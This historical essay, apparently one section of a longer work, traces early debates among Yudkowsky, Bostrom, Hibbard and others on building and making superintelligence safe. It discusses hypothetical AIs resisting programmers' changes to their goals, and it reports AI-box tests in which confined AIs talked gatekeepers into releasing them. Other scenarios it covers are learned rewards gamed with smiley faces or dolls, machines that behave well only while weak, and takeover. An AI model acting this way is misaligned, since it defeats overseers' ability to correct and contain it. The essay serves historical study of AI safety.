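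Bostrom would have favoured human survival even if it were slightly immoral, because people want to survive. He also made an argument that Yudkowsky, who doubted that human life had value, should have taken seriously. The universe has room for a few humans who refuse to upload, he argued, so sparing them would waste little if human life turned out to be worthless. If it turned out to have great value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than anything Hitler did. Yudkowsky had given human awareness a 40 per cent chance of being good, which makes sparing those humans look well worth the small waste. He could reject the argument only by trusting the superintelligence both to know whether human life had value and to care, and Bostrom had already questioned whether it would care.

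Billy Brown, another member, asked why anyone should build a self-improving mind. Brown (1998) agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could put durable constraints on one. He instead proposed a powerful tool with a single goal. It would stop running once it achieved that goal, lack full self-awareness and be unable to rewrite itself while it ran. It could still write other programs, including better AIs, so self-improvement would continue more slowly. Brown hoped that people could use the tool to enhance their own intelligence in time to avoid an AI takeover.

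John Clark thought that wiring certain actions into an AI would only make it more likely to go insane, and that nobody could outsmart something vastly more intelligent. Bostrom replied on 8 December that "if nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." He wanted to choose the machine's values so that it would not wish to hurt anyone, and did not want to restrain it at all.

Bostrom was more cautious than Yudkowsky about timing but much more optimistic about engineering. In February 1999 he told Brown that people could easily avoid unintended consequences by giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators had intended. He expected confinement or close monitoring to be enough for machines near the human level. He also argued that a machine like his imaginary maker of park benches would keep its original purpose, because an agent can change its lesser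 aims to serve deeper ones but has nothing by which to judge the deepest. He warned, however, that if competition produced AIs indifferent to human welfare, they might annihilate humanity and take its resources.

Yudkowsky now doubted that superintelligences would have goals, since he thought goal systems were peculiar to human minds. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour is by definition purposeful. A military commander may feel no emotion, but he still has to know what he is trying to achieve. If Bostrom was right, a superintelligence without goals was impossible, and its makers would have to choose its goals or leave them to chance.

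### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was afraid of nanotechnological weapons, and in a message that Brown quoted, he said that he was hurrying mainly "to beat the nanotechnologists". Drexler had imagined that nanotechnology would use tiny machines, called assemblers, that could copy themselves. One danger was "grey goo", in which runaway copying machines consume everything on Earth. Yudkowsky wrote that if nuclear war did not destroy humanity in 2000, grey goo would do so a few years later.

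Yudkowsky soon worried less about accidents than about war. On 5 January 1999 he wrote that humanity's main hope of survival lay in "a quick kill via AI", meaning an AI finished before nanotechnological weapons were. Nuclear powers had deterred one another because each could expect to be destroyed in return. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnological weapons would be more destructive, could be developed with less visible warning, and would offer better chances in a surprise attack and larger rewards for using them. A nuclear power that saw a rival close to having them might strike first. Researchers associated with the Foresight Institute hoped for "active shields", or defensive nanomachines. He conceded that these might stop a malfunctioning assembler, but he expected military designs to beat them every time.

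By November Yudkowsky had stopped worrying about grey goo, because he thought any half-sane designer could avoid it. But reading about the two world wars had convinced him that countries would develop nanotech weapons and then use them.

Brown doubted the whole scenario. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. He also thought that a nuclear war would set industry back by a couple of decades at most, and that a Singularity would still follow. Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet after such a war, which would leave AI further behind the second time. In the strategy he published a year later, he admitted that he could not find a good account of the stages of the weapons' development and had trouble picturing the descent into war,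 although his whole timetable depended on that war.

The timetable itself was very tight. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical forum post, reprints odds that Yudkowsky gave in early 1999. He thought humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. The most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, and he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. His own AI design, which he called Elisson, might be ready by 2006 if everything went well, but the war could come as early as 2003. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened. AI came out at 2020, nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier, and the uploading of human minds at 2040. Uploading was too far behind to win. AI was only ten years behind, and he thought that money and talent could speed it up fairly easily. (2015 passed without anyone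 having built such weapons.)

An obvious alternative was to slow nanotechnology down. In August 1999 a member called den Otter quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he expected nanotechnology to blow up the world but would not "lift the smallest finger" against it. Den Otter replied that this made no sense in a race with such high stakes, unless nanotechnology was crucial for building the AI.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, gave several reasons for leaving nanotechnology alone. A ban in the democracies would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists. Nanotechnology might be necessary for the hardware that AI needed. Some transhumanists feared AI and put their hopes in nanotechnology, and if they and the supporters of AI tried to sabotage each other, people with less foresight would win. A legislature that had learned to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate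 AI. He acknowledged that he had inherited some of his hostility to bans from the libertarian and anarchocapitalist circles where his ideas had developed.

Yudkowsky thought that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could only choose which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because, as he told den Otter, an AI "can have a conscience". Den Otter answered that it would certainly have a will, and that a hostile mind could keep inventing new attacks, whereas nanomachines were "just stupid goo". Yudkowsky's case for hurrying therefore depended on the premise Bostrom had attacked in December, that a superintelligence would be good by default. If that premise was false, building a superintelligence first might be more dangerous than the superweapon Yudkowsky feared.

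### What a year's delay is worth

The disagreement can be reconstructed as a simple formula, though neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom used one. Suppose that a superintelligence built now would turn out well with probability q. Waiting a year brings a probability h that some other catastrophe, such as a nanotechnological war, happens first. If none does, the extra year of preparation raises the chance of a good outcome to q + d. Waiting therefore succeeds with probability (1 − h)(q + d), which is greater than q only if d is greater than qh/(1 − h). If q is 0.6 and h is 0.05, the year has to add more than about 3.2 percentage points.

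In 1998 Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would find the correct morality however long its builders had spent thinking about it, so d is zero and waiting loses whenever h is above zero. Even if his 1 per cent for "coercions" counts as a gain from preparation, it falls short of 3.2 points. Bostrom assumed that the builders choose the values and could choose them better with more time, so d is positive. He never estimated how much better, and he accepted that building superintelligence sooner might be a good rule of thumb. His example of a year's delay was explicitly hypothetical, so it doesn't follow from his premise that he would have waited.

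The threshold also rises with q. If Yudkowsky's 98 per cent for the Singularity stands in for q, and h is still 0.05, the year would have to add more than 5 points. Only 2 are left to gain, so no amount of preparation could justify the delay. By contrast, somebody who gives a hastily built superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of going well needs to gain only about half a point. A person could therefore switch from wanting haste to wanting delay without changing his mind about nanotechnology.

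Yudkowsky's own estimate of h was probably higher than 5 per cent. If his 30 per cent chance of survival is taken to mean a 70 per cent risk of destruction spread evenly over the 16 years to 2015, the risk is about 7 per cent a year. With q at 0.6, the gain from waiting would then have to be about 4.7 percentage points.

The reconstruction assumes that a good superintelligence would end the other dangers at once. Yudkowsky assumed this, but Hanson and More had argued for much slower change, and if they were right, finishing a year early would remove less of the risk. The reconstruction also leaves out the people who die while everyone waits. Yudkowsky put their number at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year, and he did not want his four living grandparents to be among them.

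Yudkowsky began a similar calculation in the *Plan* but did not finish it. One course of action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. Another lowers those chances to 20 and 45 per cent. If the Singularity is valued at 1 and every other peaceful future at 0, the safer course is better only if war is valued below −0.5. Yudkowsky never used this arithmetic. He thought it was the wrong method for any decision that was sensitive to small changes in the numbers.

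### A list for people who wanted to act

In his announcement of the Singularitarian list, dated 5 April 1999, Yudkowsky gave the launch date as both 11 April and "Sunday, March 11th". The April date must be right, because he asked people not to post yet, and 11 March 1999 was a Thursday.

Yudkowsky approved each member himself. He wanted people who could contribute time, brains, influence or money. Because he thought there were already plenty of brains, he was willing to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He hoped wealthy members would acquire some of the enthusiasts' vision and the enthusiasts would become more practical. Most posts were to be announcements. If somebody posted an opinion, another member could respond and the author could reply, but then the argument had to stop or move to the Extropians list.

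He also excluded philosophy, ethics and the question "whether a future is desirable in principle". A member could briefly cite an ethical principle when opposing a specific proposal. Anyone who wanted to continue the December argument had to do it elsewhere. This was a reasonable way to keep a working group from talking endlessly, but it meant that the people most committed to building a superintelligence could not discuss there whether it would be good.

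Until then a Singularitarian had been someone who advocated the idea of a technological singularity. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky also required Singularitarians to act on it. They did not have to be altruists, but they had to be willing to share whatever fate they expected for everyone else. He thought that creating even a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity, himself included, might be a goal worth sharing, because dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

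### *The Plan to Singularity*

On New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, told the Extropians list that the *Plan*, his practical programme, was open to the public. He gave the target date as 2010, though in the document itself he preferred 2005. The single-file version was 403 kilobytes, about the length of a book.

Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. He wanted volunteers to develop the basic design as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, as programmers had done with the Linux operating system. Companies would then build an industry around it, selling AI that helped people write and debug software. He compared a programmer to a blind person painting a picture one dot at a time, because humans have no part of the brain specialised for computer code. About half of American capital spending went on information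 technology, and he expected even a modest saving there to pay for a great deal of AI research.

This commercial product was also the route to a seed AI, since a program that understands code is on the way to understanding its own. The *Plan* had 14 technical stages, starting with a new programming language called Flare, continuing through a program that could optimise itself, and ending with Elisson and then "Transcendence". The early stages existed mostly in his notes. He had no finished design for Flare, and he called the first AI in the series "simply an idea". He estimated that the work needed about 100,000 dollars to begin and 300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, which would support two programmers. That was a small budget for the target date, but Yudkowsky was counting on the industry, not the two programmers, to do most of the work.

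Yudkowsky expected trouble from governments, though he thought a complete ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States. He wanted Singularitarians to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if they passed. He thought the project should keep copies of its materials in several countries, so that it could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If that failed, it might have to go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code. More had promised in the *Principles* of 1995 to resist the state on behalf of people who experimented on themselves, but Yudkowsky's experiment would affect everybody.

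Yudkowsky wrote that the easiest path would be for the public to hardly notice, with no interference from politicians and no television fad about the Singularity, but he doubted that this was possible. He advised supporters writing introductory articles to stay vague about what superintelligences would do, so as not to frighten readers, but never to write anything they did not believe. No organised group opposed the project yet, but that spring the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay urging people to give up such research.

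Yudkowsky also opposed a vote on the machine's goals, whereas Bostrom had wanted to let people overrule the machine by democratic decision. Yudkowsky considered the goals an engineering matter and wanted to leave them to the engineers, who would be protected from governments, public opinion and even the board of their own institute. If a democracy of Singularitarians could design the goals, he asked, why not the government, and why shouldn't every television commentator second-guess them? He admitted that the engineers might make mistakes but thought politics would be worse.

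The *Plan* also covered what to do if nanotechnology came first. Part of humanity might survive on space stations. Singularitarians could design a crude seed AI in advance, to run on the far faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. They could also store their research in Australia, so that the survivors of a nuclear war would have a head start on AI. Yudkowsky's first rule throughout was to avoid losing permanently, and he thought humanity was in no position to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

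### The Singularity Institute

The *Plan* called for a nonprofit to raise money and employ the programmers. Yudkowsky was extremely reluctant to found it himself, because he thought that he had the wrong personality and that his job was to build the AI. He asked readers to send him someone with charisma and energy. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded on 27 July 2000, and much of the *Plan* was soon out of date. Yudkowsky added a note explaining that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a small private team to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. The Institute no longer planned to use open-source development, and it might not need an AI industry. He kept the old strategy as a fallback.

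The Institute's purpose was therefore to build a superintelligence, which may surprise readers who know its later mission statements. In October 2000 it announced on its website that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. On the same page, it said it believed that an AI of its own design would be friendly to humanity, and that the Institute would not exist without this belief.

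## SL4 from 2000: how a list for hastening superintelligence turned to making it safe

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on SL4 to 6 February 2000, five weeks after Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*. In March a member forwarded a newspaper article about Bill Joy's warning that new technologies might cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Greg A, the head of a software company, replied that people could extend their control of the universe through automation, as long as they limited its growth enough to stay human.

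Yudkowsky did not want members going over the basics again, which was hard on newcomers. SL4's website directed them to a chat room that, unlike the mailing list, was "sometimes newbie-friendly". The site listed chat times in "Singularity Standard Time", the time in Atlanta, where the Singularity Institute was then based.

SL4 also differed from the Singularitarian list of 1999, where Yudkowsky had banned arguments about whether a future was desirable. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls that a central question on SL4 was whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the member eventually agreed. This account must merge several years of discussion, because when SL4 opened Yudkowsky had just written that humanity was in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity it got.

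Regular members included Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, and Wei Dai, a cryptographic engineer. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was arguing with Yudkowsky there by December 2002. Brian Atkins, who had founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky and Sabine Atkins, defended its plans on the list. Michael Anissimov, another longtime member, became the Institute's advocacy director in 2004.

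### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky published the first version of his design for a mind, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in 1998, and rushed out a second in May 2000 for a gathering of the Foresight Institute. At first he meant the machine to discover the right goal for itself. Yudkowsky (2008) later concluded in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that his 1997 goal system would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run. A machine that has not yet found its final goal has a reason to collect whatever would help with any goal, and it would keep collecting for as long as it found none.

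When Yudkowsky co-founded the Institute in July 2000, its stated purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was an important addition. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which runs to nearly 300 pages, defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits humans and does not harm them once it can make plans in the real world. Goertzel called the document the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

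Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depended on the machine being stupid or believing something false, because a machine that kept improving would outgrow these flaws. He also assumed, as a precaution, that nobody could restrain a superintelligence by force. Safety therefore had to come from the machine's goals. Timelines records that he later ran three tests of whether a confined AI could persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and that all three gatekeepers released it.

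But a machine that maximises a fixed goal has a reason to stop its programmers from changing that goal, because the changed machine would do less of what the present one values. Yudkowsky proposed making the machine treat its goals as uncertain. Its current description of friendliness would be its best guess at roughly what its programmers had been trying to convey. If a programmer objected to a plan, the machine would take the objection as evidence about its real goal and would have no reason to resist.

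Suppose, for illustration, that a machine gives a plan an 80 per cent chance of being friendly, and that programmers object to 90 per cent of unfriendly plans and 10 per cent of friendly ones. If they object to this plan, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability that it is friendly to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31 per cent, and the machine would probably drop it. If the machine had already been certain of its goals, the objection would have had no effect.

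The programmers might also be wrong, so the machine had to model how it had acquired its goals. If it traced a goal to a typing error, or to a prejudice that the programmer would disown, it could correct it. Yudkowsky wanted a "truly perfect" Friendly AI to do the right thing even if every programmer was mistaken about what that was. If somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the machine should be able to redesign itself to follow it.

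He also wanted its behaviour to depend on facts. He imagined a planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and send the cars there.

This design depends on the machine correctly understanding what it is uncertain about. If it has misunderstood what "the programmers' intentions" refers to, it will keep correcting itself towards the wrong target. Hibbard (2003) made a related complaint in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, that the Institute's guidelines relied on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He also argued that the full definition of friendliness required the machine to know most human minds well enough to separate what people share from what varies between them. Only a superintelligence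 could do that, so the programmers would have to choose the machine's values in the meantime. The next day, Yudkowsky called the theory "confessedly incomplete".

### The "naturalistic awakening"

In April 2002 Yudkowsky announced a draft of a long paper on SL4 about how evolution produced human intelligence. Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's planned AI looked very much like his account of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it while building it. He later considered this argument an excuse.

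He wrote in 2008 that a science-fiction story he never finished had changed his mind. In the story, a physical effect made particular outcomes happen without any thinking. This gave him a third example, alongside human intelligence and natural selection, of something that pushed the future into a small region of what was possible. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

An intelligent machine of this kind needs a model, which predicts the outcomes of each action, and a utility function, which scores each outcome. In the usual formula, it chooses the action *a* that maximizes the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P is the probability of an outcome given the action and U is its score. Greater intelligence improves P but doesn't change U, so a superintelligence could score the future by the number of paperclips in it, and would then fill the future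 with them.

In 1998 Yudkowsky had believed that a superintelligence would discover what was right and therefore do it. He now thought that intelligence did not guarantee good goals, as Bostrom had argued with his park bench example. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of the 2008 essays, he traced his error to an unexamined assumption that if something is right, there must be an argument for it that would compel any mind.

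One reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms, and did not see why the piece was important. Another, Roko, objected that many minds do not maximise a utility function, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become maximisers as they rewrite themselves. He argued that a utility function scores a fixed set of possible states, and that a mind rapidly becoming more intelligent would soon find that set out of date. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers. Roko's objection is a good reason to doubt that every superintelligence would be a single-minded optimiser. But it does not restore the old premise, since a mind with changing goals could also change them for the worse.

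Yudkowsky's other beliefs changed much less. He still expected a hard takeoff, distrusted regulation and wanted to build the first superintelligence. But he no longer had a reason for everyone to hurry. By 2004 he was warning that faster computers made it easier to wipe out humanity, because they let people get an AI to work by brute force without understanding what they were doing. He thought faster computers did nothing to make Friendly AI easier. In terms of the delay calculation for 1998, he now believed that a hastily built superintelligence would almost certainly go badly and that preparation was worth a great deal. Those beliefs gave him reason to want his competitors to slow down, but he did not expect them to, so he wanted the careful project to finish first.

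### What he remembered and what he wrote at the time

Yudkowsky gave two accounts of his change of mind, with different dates. In 2004 he wrote that he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality at 16 and had not acknowledged the problem until he was 20. He turned 20 in September 1999, about five months before SL4 opened. In 2008 he placed the decisive moment after the paper of April 2002, but warned readers that he could hardly bear to look at his old writing and was not sure of the order of events, or even of the years. A commenter thought that most of it had happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out.

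Documents from the time suggest that there were two changes. The first came in 2000, between the *Plan* in January and the founding of an institute to build a *Friendly* AI in July, which fits the 2004 account. The second came between June 2001 and May 2003. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into computers to do it. He played down the danger, arguing that the example is frightening only because everyone who hears it knows that such behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood what they know might need no compromises in its design.

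By 10 May 2003 he was writing to SL4 in a very different tone. He told Hibbard that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident." He wanted to describe morality entirely in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses and computations it knew how to perform. That is close to what he later called his naturalistic awakening. In 2008 he wondered how he had missed something so obvious for six years, which puts the realization in 2003 if the six years are counted from 1997.

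Yudkowsky's memory of why he recommended Friendly AI in 2001 does not quite match the record. He recalled doing so just to be sure, without knowing whether an unfriendly superintelligence was even possible. But in June 2001 he had written that failure could have unlimited negative consequences and that the future of humanity was at stake. In December Brian Atkins told SL4 that the alternative to the Institute's AI was a "higher-risk" one from somebody else. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay posted on 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had accepted the danger as a consideration without emotionally believing in it, like a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. This is a plausible explanation, though nobody can check it against an archive.

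He also insisted in 2004 that he had never thought he was wise enough to lay down commandments for an AI. His 1998 messages to Bostrom support this, but the *Plan* fits less well, since he had wanted engineers to settle the machine's goals without interference from anyone else.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If a superintelligence will not find good goals by itself, somebody has to choose them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should do what humanity would decide if people were wiser and better informed. He thought that choosing the goal was less difficult than designing any goal that would not lead it to wipe out humanity by mistake, but he feared that people would argue about the choice because it was more fun.

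Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Because Fred wants the diamond, he in a sense wants box B, and Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred wants in this sense.

The machine would start by working out each person's volition, meaning what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". The first condition covers cases like the diamond. The second covers things people would see for themselves if they had another week to think. The third covers people whose desires conflict with the kind of person they want to be. Fred may want to murder Steve out of hatred, but also believe that hatred never justifies killing and hope to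 become someone who hates nobody. If he would later be horrified at what he had wanted, the murder is not part of his volition. The fourth is needed because people form their views in company, so the machine has to predict how they would influence one another.

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to track three ways such a prediction can be unreliable. "Spread" is how far the answer depends on things nobody can predict. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when somebody will complain whether or not he gets a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

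The machine would then look for wishes that cohere. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Making something happen would require much broader agreement than preventing it. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, that may be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist, but it is no reason to fill the world with them. If the predictions were too chaotic, the machine would call a programmer or shut itself down.

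Finally, the AI would carry out the result, which might be to replace it with a different AI or with none. Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic", meaning a way to ask humanity what it wants rather than a permanent government. Within two days of writing the plan, he no longer wanted it to fix from the start how much agreement was necessary, because such rules might make it too hard to replace a bad first version. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

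Members of SL4 were confused by the idea that a volition could *do* anything. On 12 June 2004 Yudkowsky explained to Michael Roy Ames that the machine's own decisions should approximate what humanity would decide. He said it should not treat human wishes as targets to satisfy, because it could then alter people to make them easy to satisfy.

Yudkowsky's main argument for such an elaborate scheme was that every short list of rules leaves things out. If human values were the sum of 245 components, and ten commandments captured the first ten perfectly, the machine would sacrifice the other 235 whenever that helped with the ten. For example, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. A list would also freeze its writers' moral opinions, and he expected future generations to find some normal practices of 2004 as appalling as slavery.

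The scheme resembled Bostrom's proposal of December 1998, which Yudkowsky had rejected. He now agreed that a machine should take its values from people, but he wanted it to predict their objections instead of letting them overrule it by vote.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the new theory as clearer than the old one but doubted that human wishes would converge. He argued that if they did not, the Institute's machine might decline to create a superintelligence, and somebody else would then build one by another method. This is a serious objection, because shutting down safely protects people only from that machine. He also asked what would motivate the AI while it was still learning to predict humanity. Yudkowsky had no finished answer and conceded that some of the problems he was working on might be impossible or badly defined.

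### Hibbard's happy humans

Hibbard published his own proposal in a computer graphics journal in February 2001. He wanted machines to feel "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first train a simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what it had learned into a more powerful machine as its source of reward. The more powerful machine would learn to predict how happy people would be and to act in ways that made them happier.

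Hibbard thought politics mattered more than design, because rich companies and governments would build the most powerful machines and give them values such as profit or military power. He believed only a public movement and strong regulation could stop this. In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, must start with human happiness as its only value. (A single advanced AI chip now reaches that speed.) In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and an international agency would carry out the inspections. He admitted he had no experience of regulation, but said he was surer that having no regulation would be dangerous.

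Yudkowsky answered that the machine could satisfy this rule with a happiness drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well until it became powerful enough to replace people with dolls. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. Babies, he said, start by responding to warmth, milk and smiles, and grow up to love their mothers. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

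The example shows that simple rewards can grow into love in a human child. But a child's brain also has emotions that evolution has shaped in many other ways, while a machine might have only the rewards.

The quarrel resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that any superintelligence could tell a person from a smiley face, and that he had since improved the proposal. In his 2004 version, the machine would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and check its judgments against those of the humans it currently recognised.

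Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the versions. He argued that a learning program finds a rule that fits the examples it has seen. While the machine is weak, it cannot make trillions of tiny smiling faces, so its trainers can never mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the trainers' "frantic frowns" are outweighed by so many smiles. A superintelligence might know that its makers had meant something else, but it would not hand back its code for correction, because "the AI *is* the code." The 2004 version is open to the same problem, because if the machine began to count dolls as humans, the dolls could confirm its judgment.

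Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had described specific failures, not a general problem. In *Reply to AIRisk* he added that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is a framework for separating a machine's motives from its means and does not depend on any one algorithm. He was right that a few examples cannot show that every learned reward would be fatal, and Yudkowsky went too far in 2003 when he called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal". But a general framework does not supply the right motive, and Hibbard had not shown how to ensure that the machine learned it. A machine could recognise what people mean without being motivated by it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made the same mistake for some years, and his answer to the Riemann example in 2001 looks a lot like Hibbard's answer to the smiley faces.

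In the same message, he called *Creating Friendly AI* a legitimate example of what not to do. He returned to the dispute in *Magical Categories* in 2008. In September 2012, Hibbard added a note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column" to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his list of writings. That December, he became a research associate of the Institute.

They did not settle the argument about politics. Yudkowsky thought that regulators would be unable to tell a safe design from a dangerous one, and that there is "no divine right of democracy". Samantha Atkins, another member, found Hibbard's faith in the public "touching", given how many Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. This reminded Hibbard of his debates in the 1960s and 1970s with Marxists, who also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people. Before the first Singularity Summit in May 2006,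 Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how it would get anyone else to use its design.

### Builders and defenders of the machine

Goertzel thought the real disagreement was about speed. In a message of 23 May 2003, which Hibbard quoted in his answer to Yudkowsky and others, Goertzel divided the list into people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. Those who expected a soft takeoff could hope to learn how to make AI safe by building weak systems first. Hibbard trusted in how AIs were brought up, and in a passage that Durant Schoon quoted, he recommended that the teachers of young AIs be well-adjusted people, screened as carefully as those who control major weapons.

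Yudkowsky's mannequins are also an argument against learning by building. If a machine behaves well only because it is too weak to do anything else, its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do later. Early experiments might still expose other mistakes, but the builders cannot assume that a well-behaved young AI will stay that way, especially if it improves quickly.

Other critics complained that a friendly AI would be a kind of slave. Jeff Bone (2001) made a milder version of this complaint in *Re: Sysop yet again*. He was discussing the "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run the solar system much as an operating system runs a computer. Bone thought that Friendliness wrongly tried to constrain a "Power", or superhuman mind, by the values of people who could not imagine what it would care about. He also feared that a demand for safety would crush liberty, as he thought was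 already happening after the attacks of 11 September.

Atkins replied that nobody was giving a Power orders, because "Powers decide for themselves what they want to do". The Institute only wanted to start with a mind that was unlikely to become unfriendly. A machine that sincerely cares about people is not a slave in the ordinary sense, because it has no contrary wishes to suppress. It is less clear whether its makers are entitled to choose what it will care about, but they cannot build it without influencing that.

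Bone thought that superintelligence "can't happen fast enough" and that a Power would inevitably take over. But he told Atkins that he was rooting for the Institute and that its plan was the best available. In December 2001, someone could still want superintelligence as soon as possible while supporting the people trying to make it safe.

### The move to the blogs

On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The early member recalls that many people on the list believed in the danger by then but were no help because they did not know how to think well enough. Yudkowsky was once so frustrated by the member's failure to do basic Bayesian reasoning that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem.

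Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote much of the planned book there in a long series of posts, including the essays on his own mistakes. In February 2009 he used his posts to start LessWrong, a community site where readers could write their own posts and vote on others'. SL4's discussion moved with him, and the subscriber who proposed closing the list in March 2011 calculated that LessWrong was about a thousand times more active. Hardly anyone responded to the proposal, and he soon unsubscribed, having received only spam since his last message.

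## Two answers to dangerous technology, 2000 to 2006: existential risk and the proactionary principle

SL4 was about five weeks old when the April 2000 issue of *Wired* went on sale with a cover story urging people to give up some of the technologies SL4's members most wanted. Its writer, Bill Joy, was a computing insider who was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had created much of a widely used version of the Unix operating system.

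In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he listened to the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue with John Searle in a hotel bar. Kurzweil thought people would turn into robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Until then Joy had regarded intelligent robots as science fiction. He read Kurzweil's forthcoming book, and then a new one by Moravec, who expected that in a completely free market robots would outbid people for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

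Joy was most afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. An engineered virus can multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and secret information, whereas the new technologies might need only knowledge that anyone could copy. A small group or one angry person might then do as much damage as a government.

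Joy considered defences and rejected them. He thought Drexler's active shields, for example, might attack the living world they were meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He thought the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that verification would be harder for the new technologies, because companies were doing most of the research. Inspectors would have to look inside private firms, and engineers would need the courage to report violations. The precedent is also weaker than he suggested, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and went on making biological weapons in secret.

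### A common opponent

On the Extropians list, M. E. Smith predicted that many members would disagree with Joy because he wanted to prevent the end of humanity. Transhumanists hoped humans would turn into something better, so "the end of humanity" could describe their goal as well as a disaster. Another member called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff", while Ken Clements expected it to be "a watershed event". Max More had not read it yet, but he was on a private *Wired* mailing list with Joy and offered to pass on questions.

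More gave his full answer in May, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, and six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that could heal them or arm them. If only responsible countries held back, they would be disarming themselves. More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences at the same time.

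He also called relinquishment "ethically appalling". Joy feared the extinction of humanity, but More saw it happening already, "one by one", as people aged and died. More thought medicine based on the new technologies might save people from this.

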